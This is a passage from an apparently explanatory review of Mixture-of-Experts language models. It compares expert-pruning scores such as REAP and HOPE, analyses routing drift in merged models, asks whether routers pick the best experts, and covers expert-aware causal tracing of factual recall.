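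In *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call the part in brackets the substitution error and the rest the renormalization error. They treat the renormalization error as small because pruning usually removes experts with low gate weights and replaces them with experts that were nearly selected. In this example it is not small, because expert 2 had most of the weight.

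Gate weights make a large difference. When Tian and colleagues added the selected experts back one at a time in OLMoE's last layer, the second-ranked expert lowered the loss by 0.0906 and the eighth-ranked one by 0.0030. A frequency count counts both selections equally, although their effects differ thirtyfold. The low-ranked experts still matter as a group. In the same layer, replacing the seven experts below the top one raised the loss by 0.085 more than replacing the top one did.

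The size of an expert's output doesn't reliably indicate its importance either. Three experts in Qwen3's last layer also produce extreme values, but they come too late to help form the attention sink. When Su and colleagues removed them, perplexity rose from 8.70 to 8.71, while removing the super experts raised it to 59.86.

How well other experts can replace the usual ones depends on the whole mixture. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examines models made by combining the weights of several trained models, which changes many routing choices. It keeps the hidden state and the experts fixed, and compares the output under a source model's route with the output under the merged model's route. The experts added to a route hardly resembled the ones removed, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 even for the closest pair. Yet the combined outputs had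 an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.98.

Much of that agreement comes from experts in both routes. Random routes with the same overlap and gate weights scored only 0.11 to 0.15 lower. This difference suggests that the router's alternatives are better substitutes than random ones. An expert can therefore compute something different from what every other expert computes and still be replaceable, because the rest of the mixture supplies most of the output. However, cosine similarity ignores vector length, so these figures do not guarantee that the model's predictions stay the same.

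### Pruning scores compared

Pruning methods run a model on a sample of text, score every expert and delete those with the lowest scores. Tseng and colleagues compared five methods. In the table, $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which expert $i$ ran, and sums and averages cover only those tokens.

| Method | Score for expert $i$ | Does usage raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | $n_i$ | yes |
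| EAN | sum of $\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ | yes |
| MAN | average of $\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ | no |
| REAP | average of $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ | no |
| HOPE | scores sets of experts, using pairs | no |

REAP scores an expert by multiplying the length of its output by its gate weight and averaging the result over the tokens the expert processes. Suppose two experts each run on 125 tokens of a 2,000-token text. The first expert's gate-weighted output has length 1 on every token it processes. The second's has length 1 on 124 tokens and length 500 on the first token of the text. Both have the same routing frequency, but REAP gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of about 5, so it would keep the second over the first.

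HOPE, the method that Tseng and colleagues propose, also considers which experts run together. For each pair it computes

$$F_{ij} = \text{average of } g_i\, g_j\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert\, \lVert E_j(x) \rVert$$

over the tokens on which both ran. It then looks for the set of experts to delete that has the smallest total of $F_{ij}$ over all pairs in the set, including each expert paired with itself. Using only the self-pairs, it chose the same experts as REAP in their tests. The larger an expert's contribution alongside others in the set, the more it costs to delete them together.

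The tests covered two Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4.5-Air, with between 10% and 50% of the experts in each layer deleted. The experts to delete were chosen using either coding instructions or records of an AI system fixing software. This gave 54 comparisons on a set of general benchmarks and a harder software-engineering benchmark. Routing frequency came last in 43 comparisons, REAP in 5 and HOPE in 1. HOPE came first in 39% and REAP in 15%.

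HOPE's advantage was largest when the most experts were deleted. On the software-engineering benchmark, it beat REAP in all six comparisons at 50% pruning, by 2.8% on average. Pruned models occasionally did as well as the intact ones, so deleting a quarter of the experts does not always reduce performance by 10%.

The results are strong evidence that frequency is a worse guide to pruning than scores that use the experts' outputs. They do not show that frequency is useless, because Tseng and colleagues did not compare it with random deletion. The two leading methods, HOPE and REAP, do not score an expert higher for running often.

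None of the five scores measures what a replacement could do. They use the lengths of outputs but not their directions, so HOPE penalizes deleting two experts whose outputs cancel as heavily as deleting two whose outputs reinforce each other. Tseng and colleagues prove that the squared substitution error is at most $(1+\rho)^2$ times the squared total length of the deleted contributions, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the longest expert output in the layer to the shortest. If that ratio is 100, the factor is about 10,000. They acknowledge that the bound is conservative, and the main evidence for HOPE is the benchmark results.

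Importance also depends on the text. Repeating a method on the same kind of text selected nearly the same experts, with an overlap above 0.95 (1 would mean identical sets). Between the two kinds of text, which both involve programming, the overlap was only about 0.6 for both HOPE and REAP. Importance scores therefore need to be reported with the text used to measure them, as routing preferences do.

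### Whether the router picked the best experts

Deleting an expert tests whether the model performs well without it. A related test keeps every expert and checks whether selecting different ones would improve the prediction of the next token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* applies this test to correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote for hard mathematics problems. For each token, the researchers took the 32 experts with the highest router scores in the last layer and drew 32 alternative sets of eight from them, favouring experts with higher scores. They ran the model with each set and recorded the probability it gave to the actual next token.

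They called a token confident if this probability averaged more than 0.9 over the alternatives, fragile if it averaged 0.5 or less, and ambiguous otherwise. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| Router's own choice was the best of 33 | 51.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Router's own choice was in the top 10 | 80.5 | 26.5 | 36.7 |
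| Probability of the next token, router's choice | 99.6 | 77.9 | 40.2 |
| Probability of the next token, best choice | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 |

The paper concludes that the router aligns well with usefulness on confident tokens and is uninformative on fragile ones. But almost any selection works on confident tokens, so the router's success there is weak evidence that it chooses well. On fragile tokens, its choice ranked first of 33 less often than the 3% expected by chance, but in the top ten slightly more often than the expected 30%. This could happen if the router's choice is usually decent and the random alternatives vary more, which would put them at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

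The 20-point gap on fragile tokens also depends partly on hindsight. The researchers picked the best of 33 selections after seeing which token came next, but a router has to choose beforehand. They also note that the model may have predicted some of these tokens correctly by chance.

To test whether a router could learn to choose better, the researchers retrained only the last layer's router to favour the selections that had worked best. This slightly raised the chance of solving competition problems within a given number of attempts, in both Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b, so a router can learn to make at least some better selections. The paper attributes the router's failures to training, in which the prediction loss reflects only the experts that ran, not how the others would have performed.

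The pattern on fragile tokens was similar in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite but weaker in OLMoE, where the router's choice was in the top ten for 59% of fragile tokens, about twice the chance rate.

Tian and colleagues judged routers more favourably after measuring how well the selected experts' main directions account for a token's hidden state. When they used other sets of experts that were selected equally often, the unexplained part was between 1% and 90% larger depending on the layer, with a median of 28%. They also replaced one selected expert at a time with the highest-scoring expert that the router had not selected. The selected expert explained more of what remained in all 39 comparisons.

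This shows that the router is consistent, but not that its choices are useful. An expert's directions come from the tokens the router sends to it, so another token routed there will tend to fit them.

The two studies agree that the router's selections are not arbitrary but differ on whether they are the best available. Tian and colleagues averaged over all tokens and compared the selected experts with others of similar load, while *When Are Experts Misrouted?* separates hard tokens from easy ones and draws its alternatives from experts that the router scored highly. The findings are compatible because a selection can suit a token's hidden state better than most others and still predict the next token worse than another that the router scored highly.

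A test of factual recall in Mixtral fits this reading. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) describes adding noise to the subject of a factual statement, then restoring what particular experts in layer 19 would have contributed without the noise. Restoring the two experts that the router had selected recovered more of the correct answer than the average for other pairs. The paper cautions that the selected pair did not necessarily beat every alternative. The comparison may also favour the selected pair automatically, if experts that did not run had no contribution to restore.
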